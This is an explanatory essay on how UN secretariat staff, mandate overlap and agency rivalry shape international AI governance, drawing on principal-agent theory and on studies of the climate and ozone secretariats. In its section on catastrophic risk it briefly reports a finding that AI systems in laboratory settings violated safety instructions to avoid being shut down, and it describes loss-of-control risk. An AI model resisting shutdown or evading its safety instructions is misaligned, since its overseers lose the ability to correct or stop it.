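# How secretariat staff and rivalry between UN agencies shape international AI governance

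## Who are the officials involved, and which UN bodies deal with AI?

International AI governance is the collection of agreements, standards, expert reports and regular meetings through which governments try to deal with artificial intelligence together. A good part of it takes place at the United Nations, where member governments take the formal decisions and permanent staff organise the meetings. The staff that serve an organisation, a treaty or a recurring meeting are called its secretariat. Several UN bodies have staff working on AI, and scholars of international organisations have long argued about how much such staff matter. Staff have no vote, but they write many of the papers that governments vote on, and they stay after diplomats have moved on to their next posting.

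Two of the UN's institutions for AI are new. Governments created both in August 2025 through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which diplomats call resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 for three years. They serve as individuals and write a yearly report on what research has found about AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a project on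 civil society and digital policy. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue produces no binding text. Its two co-chairs write a summary, and *UN AI Governance*, by the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital, notes that governments do not negotiate this summary, which lowers its political weight. Governments kept military AI out of the remit of both institutions. They may decide whether to continue the two when they review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that first promised them, at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

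### What a secretariat does in an ordinary year

Months before governments meet to negotiate, secretariat staff draw up a provisional agenda, which lists the items for discussion and their order. They write background papers on those items or hire consultants to write them. They also collect governments' written views and condense them into a short summary for delegates. The chair may then ask the staff for a first draft of the text to be negotiated, because 193 governments can amend a draft far more easily than they can write one together.

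During the meeting, the staff keep the list of speakers, advise the chair on procedure and produce each new version of the draft, often overnight. Afterwards they write the report or help the chair with a summary. They also prepare budgets. In the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, delegates cannot vote on a proposal that costs money until the Secretary-General's staff have estimated the cost.

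Advising the chair is the hardest of these tasks for an outsider to see. A chair is normally a diplomat who does the job for a year or two on top of regular embassy work and may not know the subject. The United Nations (2026) announced in June that the co-chairs of the first Dialogue were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Neither country has a large diplomatic service. The staff can tell a chair what delegates agreed five years ago, who objected and which phrase overcame the objection.

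Governments keep a check on staff at each of these points. The meeting has to adopt the provisional agenda, and any delegation can object to a sentence in a draft. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, staff may not seek or take instructions from any single government, and governments promise not to try to influence them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had a small staff, with 21 people named in its first report. A UN under-secretary-general coordinated them, and eight of his officials handled coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Three people from the United Nations University, the UN's research institute, helped with editing and drafting. The other nine were rapporteurs, who record and report discussions: three from UNESCO, two from ITU, two from the human rights office, and one each from the industrial development organisation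 and the peacekeeping department. The three drafting assistants reported to the Panel on content and to their university only for administration. The stated reason was to protect the Panel's scientific independence, so someone had evidently considered the possibility that staff who help with wording might shape the report.

### Whom the staff answer to

The UN legally consists of many separate employers. The UN Secretariat is the staff under the Secretary-General, who has been António Guterres since 2017. The Secretary-General appoints the heads of Secretariat offices, such as the disarmament office, and can tell those offices what to do, within the limits that governments set through resolutions and the budget.

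A UN specialised agency is a separate organisation with its own treaty, members, budget and elected head. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is older than the UN. By its own account, it dates from 1865, became a specialised agency in 1947 and has 193 member states. UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture, is also a specialised agency.

A treaty secretariat serves the governments that have joined one treaty. The staff of the climate convention in Bonn and of the biodiversity convention in Montreal are the best-known examples. The Secretary-General appoints the head of each secretariat after consulting the treaty's members, but those members set the programme of work and approve the core budget. The UN has no AI treaty and so no secretariat for one, which means research on the climate and biodiversity staff may not fully apply to AI.

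The Secretary-General cannot order ITU or UNESCO to do anything. The Charter makes him chief administrative officer of the UN, and these are separate organisations, tied to the UN by agreement. Their own members choose their heads. In November 2026 ITU's member states re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as its head with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*, 2026). Her title is also Secretary-General, but here the title on its own means the head of the UN. If Guterres wanted ITU to drop a project, he could ask her or persuade governments to raise it in ITU's meetings, but he could not dismiss her. He does chair the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of the UN's many bodies meet to coordinate, but the Board works by agreement among them.

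The wording of resolution 79/325 closely follows this legal distinction. Governments "request" the Secretary-General to arrange staff support for the Panel and the Dialogue, but they only "encourage" the specialised agencies to take the results into account, "within their respective mandates and resources". A UN body's mandate is the set of tasks that governments have formally given it.

The next Secretary-General will choose the heads of several offices that work on AI and report to the position. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December the Security Council still could not agree on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). ITU and UNESCO will keep their current leaders regardless of who is chosen.

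### Who pays

Assessed contributions are dues that governments owe as members. The General Assembly sets each country's share of the UN's regular budget every three years, based mostly on the size of its economy and capped at 22 per cent. At ITU, each government instead picks its own class of payment from a fixed scale and then owes that sum. Voluntary contributions are gifts from governments, foundations and companies, which can tie the money to a purpose.

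The difference matters because a task that dues don't cover needs a donor who wants it done. In resolution 79/325, governments asked for staff support "within existing resources", which means without new dues, and invited states, companies and foundations to give voluntarily, provided that the gifts were public. The Panel's secretariat later thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder, and said the Panel could not have done its job without them. So a body that all member states created by consensus relied in its first year on three of them and a foundation. Donors therefore had a say in whether there would be a report, and staff had to spend part of their time raising money, though this doesn't prove that the donors influenced what the report said.

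### The bodies with a claim on AI

Six UN bodies come up repeatedly below because they have the broadest claims to a role in AI or coordinate the rest. Other UN bodies work on AI within their own fields, such as health or labour.

| Body | Seat | Head | Source of its claim | Main AI activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Geneva | Doreen Bogdan-Martin; member states elect | Its own treaty on telecommunications, and its members' decisions | AI for Good summit; technical standards |
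| UNESCO | Paris | Khaled El-Enany; member states elect | Its own treaty on education, science and culture | 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and help for governments in applying it |
| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) | New York, with staff in Geneva and Valencia | Amandeep Singh Gill; the UN Secretary-General appoints | General Assembly resolution 79/258 and the Global Digital Compact | Coordinating the Panel's secretariat; following up the Compact |
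| Human rights office | Geneva | High Commissioner for Human Rights; the Secretary-General appoints, the General Assembly approves | 1993 General Assembly resolution creating the post | Reports on AI, privacy and surveillance |
| Disarmament office | New York | High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; the Secretary-General appoints | General Assembly requests on weapons | Serving talks on autonomous weapons and military AI |
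| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | None of its own | ITU and UNESCO lead it jointly | A committee of senior UN officials, 2020; resolution 79/325 refers to it | Exchange of information among UN bodies; 2024 white paper |

ODET is the newest of the six. It grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy after a General Assembly decision on 24 December 2024 and opened a week later, according to UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025). Its tasks include advising the UN's leaders on technology, supporting talks among governments and cutting duplication across the UN system. In *Who we are*, ODET calls itself the system-wide "focal point for digital issues". ITU describes itself in similar terms, as "the UN agency for digital technologies", in its *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*.

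Specialists call this mandate overlap, meaning that two or more bodies have a formal claim to the same subject. It can be harmless, and is probably unavoidable on a subject as wide as AI, but it can also lead to turf competition, in which the bodies try to win tasks, money or standing at each other's expense. The Dialogue's staffing reflects the number of claims to AI. Global Partners Digital lists ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's executive office as the four partners in the Dialogue's joint secretariat. Governments also decided to hold the first Dialogue back to back with ITU's AI for Good summit. The summit and a companion forum on the information society drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries that week, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

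Senior officials set up the Working Group in October 2020, and it now has more than 50 UN bodies as members, with ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. Governments were not obliged to use a group that officials had created, but five years later they told the Secretary-General to draw on it when supporting the Panel and the Dialogue.

### Catastrophic risk, and what would count as evidence

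Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI. For example, a small group might use an AI system to make and release an engineered pathogen that it lacked the skill to make alone. The Panel reported that AI is steadily lowering the expertise such work requires, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Another example is loss of control, in which highly autonomous AI systems act in ways that people did not intend and can no longer stop. The Panel wrote that reliable methods for controlling such systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the means of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Mass cyberattack is also a catastrophic risk, but bias, job losses and deepfakes mostly are not,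 however serious they are.

Diplomats have limited time for AI, and catastrophic risks compete for it with many other topics, including access to computing power, skills, children's safety and human rights. Secretariat staff, and rivalry between the bodies they work for, might increase or reduce the attention these risks receive. Staff might put a neglected risk on an agenda, or leave it off because it divides delegations or falls outside their organisation's work. A body seeking a larger role might claim responsibility for the risk, or crowd it out with its existing projects.

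Any claim that officials shape the Dialogue has to be tested against the simpler explanation that governments decide. In resolution 79/325, governments said they wanted a Dialogue that would help AI serve the UN's development goals and close digital divides between countries. The first of the seven subjects they listed for it is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and none of the seven mentions catastrophe. If most governments care more about access to AI than about losing control of it, we don't need the habits of officials to explain a Dialogue that spends most of its time on access.

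Attention here means something observable, such as an agenda item, a passage in a report, a budget line, a staff post or a decision. Evidence for staff influence would be an outcome that differs from what governments had asked for, where the difference can be traced to something staff did. For example, a topic might enter a draft before any government had raised it and survive to the final text, or several governments might raise a danger in writing and find it missing from the staff's compilation. Evidence for the simpler explanation would be governments rewriting a staff draft, or staff papers that follow what the larger groups of countries had already said.

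ITU and the UN have almost the same member states, so if their meetings treat catastrophic risk very differently, membership cannot be the reason. The difference could come from staff, but it could also come from the delegates. Telecommunications ministries tend to send the delegates to ITU, while foreign ministries send them to New York, and ministries from the same country may disagree.

The fact that staff wrote a document is weaker evidence of their influence than it may seem. The Working Group prepared the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). Its summary opens with the concerns many global leaders had voiced about existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival, but none of the summary's recommendations names existential risk. They cover a combined toolbox of existing UN instruments,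 observatories, in-house expertise, common approaches to risk assessment, and investment to reduce the AI divide. The staff's superiors had asked for a survey of what the UN system already had, which would be mostly about existing work whoever wrote it, so the recommendations are weak evidence that officials turned a frightening subject into the work their organisations already do. The request came from committees of senior officials rather than from governments, which is slight evidence of staff influence, at least over the UN's internal papers. It is unclear whether governments would have decided anything differently without the paper, and much of what might settle the question, such as advice given to a chair before a session, is never written down.

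## How can officials without a vote influence what governments decide?

Governments give work to permanent staff because they lack the time to do it themselves, but they can't watch everything the staff do. Economists have long studied this problem in relationships like that between a client and a lawyer. The client, called the principal, gives a task to the lawyer, called the agent, who knows more law and may want something slightly different. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applied this principal-agent theory to international organisations, with member states as principals and the organisations as their agents.

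Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back, so many people with influence over an agent are not its principals. UN member states acting together are principals of the UN Secretariat, but the Omidyar Network Fund, which helped pay for the Panel's first report, is not, although it can stop paying. Hawkins and colleagues expect such outsiders to press the principals or to try to influence the agent directly.

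In principal-agent theory, "slack" is independent action by an agent (here, a UN official) that the principal (here, governments) doesn't want. It can take the form of shirking, which means doing as little as possible, or slippage, which means shifting policy towards the agent's own preferences. An official who wrote a thin paper on loss of control because the subject was hard would be shirking. An official who was told to summarise governments' views but made a case for an AI treaty instead would be engaging in slippage. So even if we knew that governments supervised their staff loosely, this theory alone wouldn't tell us whether catastrophic risk would get more or less attention as a result.

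Principals can control their agents by choosing them carefully, monitoring them and punishing them. Autonomy is the freedom an agent keeps despite these controls. It differs from discretion, which a principal grants by setting a goal and leaving the method open. The UN inspectors who searched Iraq for weapons had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results. A closely monitored secretariat with a broad brief may therefore have less autonomy than an unmonitored one with a narrow brief.

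Staff should therefore have the most freedom to act where governments monitor little, know less than the staff do, or disagree with each other. Hawkins and colleagues expect governments that disagree to delegate less in the first place. Once staff have the job, however, disagreement protects them, because governments have to agree on a punishment, and in a body that works by consensus one government that is satisfied with the staff can block it.

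### Authority that comes with the office

Principal-agent theory needs to specify what the agent wants, which Barnett and Finnemore considered its weak point in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999). A lawyer's interests exist before a client hires them, so we can describe those interests in advance. By contrast, governments create an international organisation and write its mission, so it is not obvious why its staff would want anything other than to carry out that mission. One answer, which goes back to William Niskanen's work on American government agencies, is that officials want larger budgets and wider responsibilities. Barnett and Finnemore found this too crude, since many NATO officials had opposed that alliance's expansion. According to Ege (2020), scholars still disagree about what international officials want and what drives them.

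Barnett and Finnemore take their explanation from the sociologist Max Weber. People accept a bureaucracy's decisions partly because it follows impersonal rules and partly because its staff have information and training that others lack. Both sources of authority work best when officials do not seem to be exercising power. For example, a UN official who cites a rule is harder to argue with than one who states a personal preference.

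With this authority, staff can set categories, such as the UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee, which strongly affects who receives protection. They can also fix the meaning of a word. After the Cold War, UN officials argued that "security" should cover individuals as well as states, and threats from poverty and environmental damage as well as from armies. This gave their organisations reasons to work in places where they previously had none. Staff also spread models of good conduct from country to country.

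Many AI issues can be classified in more than one way. Suppose a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen. If UN staff file this under AI ethics, it goes to UNESCO and the ministries that deal with UNESCO. If they file it under international security, it goes to disarmament diplomats, who may know a lot about biological weapons but little about chatbots. Staff make this choice before any vote, and the experts and ministries involved will affect what governments later hear.

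The qualities that give staff authority can also make them fail. Barnett and Finnemore describe five such failures, and three seem likely to matter when a danger is new. Officials may reshape a mission until it fits the procedures they already have. They may apply one formula everywhere, as critics said the International Monetary Fund did when it prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. Or they may receive so little feedback that they mistake their own picture of the world for the facts. Barnett and Finnemore cite James Ferguson's study of Lesotho, which found that the World Bank had described a country that historians and geographers would hardly recognise, but whose problems were exactly those the Bank knew how to solve.

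The remaining failures develop inside an organisation over time. Small exceptions to a rule may accumulate until nobody remembers that they were exceptions, and departments whose staff have different training may pull the organisation in different directions. Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study of how exceptions build up in an international organisation, but suggested that the refugee agency's growing tolerance of returning refugees to unsafe countries might be an example.

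Most of Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's cases show that staff can have influence, but not how common that influence is. They accept that a sceptic could see the categories and norms of international organisations as the ones that strong states favour, and that scholars would have to test this. They expanded their argument in the book *Rules for the World* (2004), but it is still easier to find examples of it than to refute it. If officials adopt a definition that powerful governments like, we can't tell from the definition who persuaded whom.

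Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, who edited a 2009 comparison of nine environmental bureaucracies, sorted influence by its effects, which makes it easier to look for. Cognitive influence changes what people know or believe, for example through a widely read report. Normative influence changes the rules and agreements that governments negotiate. Executive influence changes what countries can do, for instance when staff train regulators. A secretariat may have only one of these kinds of influence. In their comparison, the climate secretariat in Bonn had the least freedom of the nine.

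### A worked example of drafting power

In political science, agenda-setting means limiting the options from which others choose. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out the basic logic in the late 1970s for American school budgets, and it also applies to staff who draft texts for governments.

Suppose we could measure the UN's attention to catastrophic AI risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and that it now stands at 10. Each government has a preferred level and likes other levels less the further they are above or below it. If no new text passes, attention stays at 10. Everyone knows what everyone else wants, and a government accepts a new text that it likes exactly as much as the present situation.

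An official without a vote can influence a decision by controlling the draft, if governments must take the text or leave it. Suppose the present level of attention is 10 and the decisive government wants 40. This might be the middle government in a majority vote, so that whatever it accepts will pass. It prefers a text at 60 to the present level, because 60 is only 20 points from what it wants and 10 is 30 points away. A text at 70 is as bad for it as the present level, and it would refuse 71. An official who wants 60 can therefore write 60, and one who wants 90 would write 70.

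If governments can amend the draft freely, the government that wants 40 proposes replacing 60 with 40. Every government that wants 40 or less supports the change, and together they have a majority. The result is 40, whatever the official wrote. The official could get 60 only because amendments were banned.

The UN prefers to decide by consensus, which leaves the official much less influence. Suppose that governments wanting 20, 40 and 70 must all agree to a take-it-or-leave-it text. The government that wants 20 is only 10 points from the present level of 10, so it refuses anything above 30. The government that wants 40 would accept up to 70, and the one that wants 70 would accept even 100. All three would accept only texts between 10 and 30, so an official who wants 60 can get no more than 30. If a government that is content with 10 must also agree, nothing can change, because every other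 level is worse for it.

If decisions require consensus and the draft can be freely amended, the governments wanting 20, 40 and 70 would settle somewhere between 20 and 30, because all three would want to raise any figure below 20. A well-judged first draft might determine where in that range they settle, shifting the outcome by at most 10 points.

Officials can also use the draft to keep attention to catastrophic risk low. An official who wants a level of 5 can't get it, because the decisive government, which wants 40, will refuse any text below 10. But the official can leave the topic out of the draft altogether. If governments can't add it, attention stays at 10. If they can, the omission works only until one of them notices and bothers to object.

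The limit of 70 also depends on how satisfied the decisive government is with the current level of attention. If attention stood at 0, that government would be 40 points from its favourite level and would accept anything up to 80. If attention stood at 30, it would refuse anything above 50. Staff therefore have more room in a neglected field than in one where governments are already fairly content.

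Real negotiations are more complicated, because governments trade concessions on AI for concessions on other issues, officials can only guess what each delegation will accept, and attention can't be measured on a single scale. Few UN texts are formally closed to amendment, but a chair's compromise presented in the early hours of the last day nearly is, because reopening one paragraph may lose the whole text. The staff who help write that compromise have more power than the staff who wrote the first draft months earlier, at least when governments really want an agreement.

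### When staff help to design new organisations

In the example, the present level of attention was fixed. If staff could raise it from 10 to 30 without asking permission, they would be in a much stronger position. Governments that want 40 or 70 would refuse to return to 10, so the consensus rule that used to keep the level at 10 would keep it at 30.

Tana Johnson argues in *The Making of Global Governance* (2014), the opening chapter of her book *Organizational Progeny*, that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, came about in a similar way. In 1985 staff of the UN Environment Programme wanted a new international institution for climate change. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other governments opposed it and preferred to leave the subject to their own agencies. The staff organised conferences and lobbied Washington. Then,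 with colleagues from the World Meteorological Organization, they set up a scientific advisory group on greenhouse gases without waiting for governments. Washington could no longer avoid having an international climate body, and by 1987 the Reagan administration was proposing one over which it would have more control. In the negotiations, UN officials secured some protection for the new body, including UN money that made it less dependent on American contributions.

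This protection seems to have lasted. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration campaigned abroad to replace the American scientist who chaired the climate panel with an Indian economist. Its candidate won, said he was no "toady" of the United States, and criticised American environmental policy.

To find out how often staff take part in such designs, Johnson drew a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations from a standard yearbook. Governments acting alone created all the sampled organisations founded before 1945. Staff of existing organisations helped design about 40 per cent of those founded between 1945 and 1949, and between about 55 and 80 per cent of those founded in each decade since. Across the whole sample, staff helped design 65 per cent.

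That figure counts staff participation, which can be slight. Johnson's categories run from supplying information, through sponsoring conferences and drafting proposals, to creating the organisation more or less alone. Her stronger evidence is that the more staff set the design agenda, the weaker governments' controls over the organisation were. These controls include vetoes, financial dominance and frequent oversight meetings. *Are states losing control to IOs?* (Busby, 2015), a review of the book, reports her estimate that governments were 46 percentage points less likely to hold oversight meetings at least once a year where staff had designed the organisation with little or no government input.

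Governments might leave the design to staff in the very cases where they don't intend to supervise closely. If so, staff influence would explain less than it seems to. Johnson tried to address this by comparing otherwise similar organisations, which helps but can't remove every hidden difference.

Johnson also cautions that her theory may not hold for high politics, meaning matters that touch a state's security or survival, or where a small and capable group of governments designs the organisation. Only 13 per cent of the sampled organisations dealt mainly with high politics. Catastrophic AI risk arguably counts as high politics, at least for the governments whose companies build the most advanced systems. If those governments see it that way, the theory gives us little reason to expect UN staff to have much influence over it, even if they have considerable influence over AI skills and education.

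Busby doubts that the line between high and low politics is so stable. Governments can ignore a subject for years and then take charge of it. After reports in 2011 that recipients had diverted money from the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, American pressure led the board to impose a new general manager on the fund's executive director, who resigned. Governments can also cut an organisation's funding or work through other organisations instead. Busby adds a distinction that matters for the UN's AI work. The climate panel gives advice and has some protection from governments, while the climate treaty's secretariat serves the meetings where governments make decisions, and governments control it closely.

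### Could governments do the work themselves?

In *A New Statecraft?* (1999), Andrew Moravcsik doubted that international officials have much influence, even where they are active. Governments have millions of employees, experienced diplomats and a direct interest in the outcome, so he questioned why they would need a handful of international officials to think of ideas or broker compromises.

Moravcsik tested whether officials without a vote were essential to the five major bargains that built the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, between the 1950s and the early 1990s. The European Commission was a strong test case because it had about fifteen thousand staff and more formal powers in daily business than almost any other international bureaucracy, but it had no vote in these five negotiations, which governments decided unanimously. If its officials had been essential,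 governments would have lacked proposals, compromises or information until the Commission supplied them. Moravcsik found that governments usually had plenty, and that the Commission's efforts generally came too late, duplicated what governments were already doing, or failed.

The exception was the Single European Act of the mid-1980s, which committed governments to a single market. The measures involved customs forms, industrial standards, food rules and government purchasing, which were handled by many ministries. No one minister had both the knowledge and the incentive to assemble them into one plan, but officials in the Commission and members of the European Parliament did. Even so, they did not change who gained from the deal. Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, would have preferred monetary integration, but when he toured the capitals he found wide support only for the single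 market.

Catastrophic AI risk partly fits that exception. Engineered pathogens concern health ministries and security agencies, cyberattacks concern others, and in many governments nobody may be responsible for loss of control of AI systems. A secretariat might write one proposal covering all three, which no ministry would do. Like Delors, it would still need governments that wanted the result.

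Moravcsik's *A New Statecraft?* also criticised a research method. Scholars had tended to study successful negotiations in which some official had been energetic, and then to credit the official. In *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* (1999), a reply to his critic Oran Young, he compared an official's activity to the oxygen in a fire. It may have been necessary, but if it is always available it doesn't explain why this particular fire started. He thought scholars too readily credited Mostafa Tolba, among others. Tolba was the head of the UN Environment Programme and is central to Johnson's account of the climate panel. Johnson can partly answer the criticism of method, because her sample includes organisations that staff had no part in designing. For the climate panel, the disagreement depends on whether Washington would have proposed such a body without Tolba's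 pressure, which is hard to know.

The best reply to Moravcsik is that the UN has nearly 200 members of very different kinds, not a dozen rich democracies. He himself warned that officials might have more opportunities for influence in such organisations. In his reply to Young, he accepted that governments may find it harder to reach good bargains when there are more of them and some have less expertise. But he didn't accept that better officials would solve the problem, since many talks stall because governments face opposition at home.

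Staff are most likely to have influence when delegations are small. A mission of three or four diplomats may cover health, trade, refugees and AI in the same week. It has the formal right to amend any draft but may have nobody who can write the amendment, so it can do little more than accept or reject what staff have written. This appears to be the normal situation, since only about 5 per cent of the organisations in Johnson's sample began with a focus on developed states alone.

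Large delegations can still rewrite the draft, and small ones often follow their regional group or the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, instead of the secretariat. But small states are numerous, and each has a vote in the General Assembly. In the late 1940s and the 1950s, UN officials including David Owen and Hans Singer encouraged poor countries to use their numbers there to demand the development institutions that the officials wanted. Powerful governments that had at first refused eventually gave way, and the campaign led to the UN Development Programme. The officials' influence depended on persuading governments that had votes and their own reasons to want development money.

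### How researchers try to detect influence

In 2016 Eckhard and Ege reviewed 83 books and articles from fifty years of research and found general agreement that international staff influence policy. How much influence they have depends on the scope of a decision and how politically prominent it is. There was far less agreement about how staff exert that influence. Moravcsik's criticism applies to the finding that staff influence policy, because if scholars choose cases in which staff were active, 83 studies can share the same bias.

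The most common method is process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs a decision step by step from documents and testimony and asks at each step what would have happened otherwise. Johnson used it to study the climate panel. It can show that staff proposed something before any government did, which a statistical table rarely can. But it can't reconstruct steps that nobody recorded. It also produces findings one case at a time, which Ege, Bauer and Wagner (2020), in *Improving generalizability in transnational bureaucratic influence research*, saw as an obstacle to general conclusions.

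A researcher can also compare successive versions of a text and count how much of the staff's wording survived. This looks more objective, but it can overstate the staff's influence because experienced officials write what they expect governments to accept. In the worked example, an official who expects governments to be able to amend the draft freely might as well write 40 at once. The draft would survive word for word, although the official had no effect on the outcome. The method can also understate influence, since governments might rewrite every sentence of a staff draft but keep its list of topics, which may have been the part that mattered.

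Interviews can reveal what documents leave out, but the people who know most have reasons to slant their accounts. Staff depend on a reputation for neutrality, so a serving official who had steered a negotiation would be unwise to say so. Retired officials may instead overstate their institution's influence. Lord Cockfield, for example, a vice-president of the Commission under Delors, later wrote that the Community made progress when the Commission had a forceful and visionary president. Diplomats are unlikely to admit that a secretariat wrote their country's position.

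Surveys reach more people and allow comparison between organisations, but they measure reputation rather than influence. A delegate who receives daily emails from the secretariat may rate it as influential, but may not have been at the dinner where ambassadors worked out the compromise. Network analysis, which maps who exchanges information with whom, has a similar flaw. A secretariat will appear near the centre of almost any such map because its job is to distribute information. A central position gives staff the chance to influence a decision, but the researcher still has to show that they did so.

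Ege et al. (2022) describe scholars as still highly divided over how to observe, measure and compare staff influence, and find it unclear how far formal independence leads to influence over policy. Moravcsik held that a convincing study has to establish what each government wanted and knew before the staff acted, and check whether anyone else was ready to do the same work. Such a study takes archival work, language skills and many interviews, which is probably why few people do one.

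Researchers have barely begun to apply these methods to AI. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) judged in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most scholarship on global AI rules described them or offered policy advice but did little to explain them. They cite a Council of Europe inventory that attributes 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021 to international organisations and 154 to national authorities. The count doesn't separate initiatives that staff thought of from those that governments brought to the organisation, a distinction needed to judge staff influence.

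## What did the climate and biodiversity treaty secretariats manage to change?

Biermann (2024), in *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene*, counts more than 1,300 environmental treaties, most with their own secretariat. These secretariats do similar work under different conditions, so researchers can study staff influence by comparing them and asking why some brought about more change than others.

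Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner began work on this question in 2000. Their programme ended with *Managers of Global Change* (2009), their comparison of nine bureaucracies. Some served particular treaties, such as those on climate, biodiversity, desertification and ozone. Others worked inside much larger organisations, including the World Bank and the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping. For each one, a researcher looked for signs of influence and then tried to explain them.

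The book's framework chapter, *Studying the influence of international bureaucracies* by Biermann, Siebenhüner and colleagues (2009), sorts the possible explanations for a secretariat's influence into three groups. The first is the type of problem, including how much it costs to solve and how much the public cares about it. The second is formal design, which covers the staff's legal powers, budget and place in the wider UN. The third is people and procedures, such as the staff's expertise, leadership and working habits. Any two secretariats differ in several of these ways at once, and nine cases are too few to separate the explanations statistically. The conclusions therefore depend on how well each researcher traced what the staff did.

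### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In *The Ozone Secretariat* (2007), Steffen Bauer studied the treaty's staff in Nairobi, who had almost no formal power. He counted eighteen people, of whom six to eight were programme officers. They had a budget of roughly $4 million a year, and conferences took 85 to 90 per cent of it. Governments had put far more money, about $1.5 billion by 2002, into a separate fund with its own small secretariat.

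Bauer still found moderate influence, and he traced most of it to the staff's knowledge. Governments had amended the protocol four times. By 2005, 179 of the 189 members had ratified the first amendment but only 100 the last, so countries had different obligations. Many national officials, especially in developing countries, needed help from Nairobi to work out what they had to report. The staff kept in touch with about 110 national ozone offices, and their advice affected how those offices carried out the treaty. One officer said the trick was to clarify important points without seeming to give advice, which governments would have resented in public.

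The staff also drafted decisions for governments, but in interviews they disagreed about whether this mattered, and each gave an account that suited them. The executive secretary told Bauer that a draft had no relevance until governments adopted it. Several programme officers said their drafts mattered more than that because they knew the subject better than most delegates.

Bauer's study also has evidence that the staff's influence was limited. The United States sought repeated exemptions for methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide that its strawberry growers wanted to keep, and withheld data about the companies that made it. The staff could do little about this because they have only the information that governments report. Campaign groups such as Greenpeace pushed harder than the staff to bring more chemicals under the treaty.

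By the 2000s the ozone staff faced fading attention, a problem for any slow-moving danger. Governments thought they had solved ozone depletion, journalists had lost interest, and environmental groups had moved on to causes that raised more money. The staff responded with information kits, children's comics, an annual ozone day and awards for national offices. Bauer considered this work important for keeping ozone on the agenda. His evidence shows how much material the staff produced, but it is much harder to tell whether the material made governments pay more attention.

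The climate secretariat in Bonn, formally the UNFCCC secretariat, was larger than the ozone secretariat but at first less influential. In the climate chapter of *Managers of Global Change*, Per-Olof Busch described its staff as making a living in a straitjacket. Using evidence mainly from the early and mid-1990s, he found that they answered governments' requests and distributed information but had "not had any autonomous political influence". On its website, the secretariat still describes itself as "the impartial administrator of the climate change process".

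Busch attributed the climate secretariat's limited influence to the type of problem it dealt with. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, governments' interests diverge widely, and no technical or administrative measure can solve the problem alone, so governments kept the decisions for themselves. Ozone depletion was easier to address because a thinner ozone layer harms every country and the dispute over industrial costs soon became a manageable question of competitiveness. The secretariats' formal design explains less, since the ozone secretariat also had a narrow mandate and its office was smaller.

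The ozone staff mostly influenced how countries carried out a commitment that governments had already made, while the climate staff in the 1990s served governments that had not yet agreed how much to cut emissions or who should do it. Catastrophic AI risk looks more like climate in this respect, because governments disagree about how serious it is and strict rules would impose costs on some of the world's most valuable companies.

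### Who drafts a climate agreement?

Joanna Depledge, a former member of the climate secretariat's staff, explained how tightly constrained officials could still have influence. In her account, summarised in *Environmental Treaty Secretariats as Attention-Seeking Bureaucracies* (Well, Jörgens and colleagues, 2024), staff have knowledge that a chair often lacks, but only the chair has the authority to put a text before governments. Staff need the chair to present their proposals as the chair's own, which gives the proposals what Depledge calls a "veil of legitimacy". When the chair is weak, staff have less influence too.

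Secretariat staff helped the chair, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela of Argentina, compile governments' proposals for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the first climate agreement with binding limits on emissions. The compilation became a negotiating text that spring, and Estrada-Oyuela issued a consolidated version in October. At each stage, somebody had to decide which proposals were variants of the same idea and which wording should represent them. Any government could object to these choices if it noticed them.

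Well and colleagues looked for similar influence in the talks that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement. They interviewed seven climate secretariat staff and fourteen biodiversity secretariat staff, studied documents and observed negotiations between 2014 and 2022. By 2015 the draft of the Paris Agreement was long, barely readable and full of competing options. One climate secretariat official said trust was too low for governments to work from a text written by any one of them, and that they did not ask the chairs to write one either. The official said that one section, which later became part of the agreement, was "entirely drafted by us".

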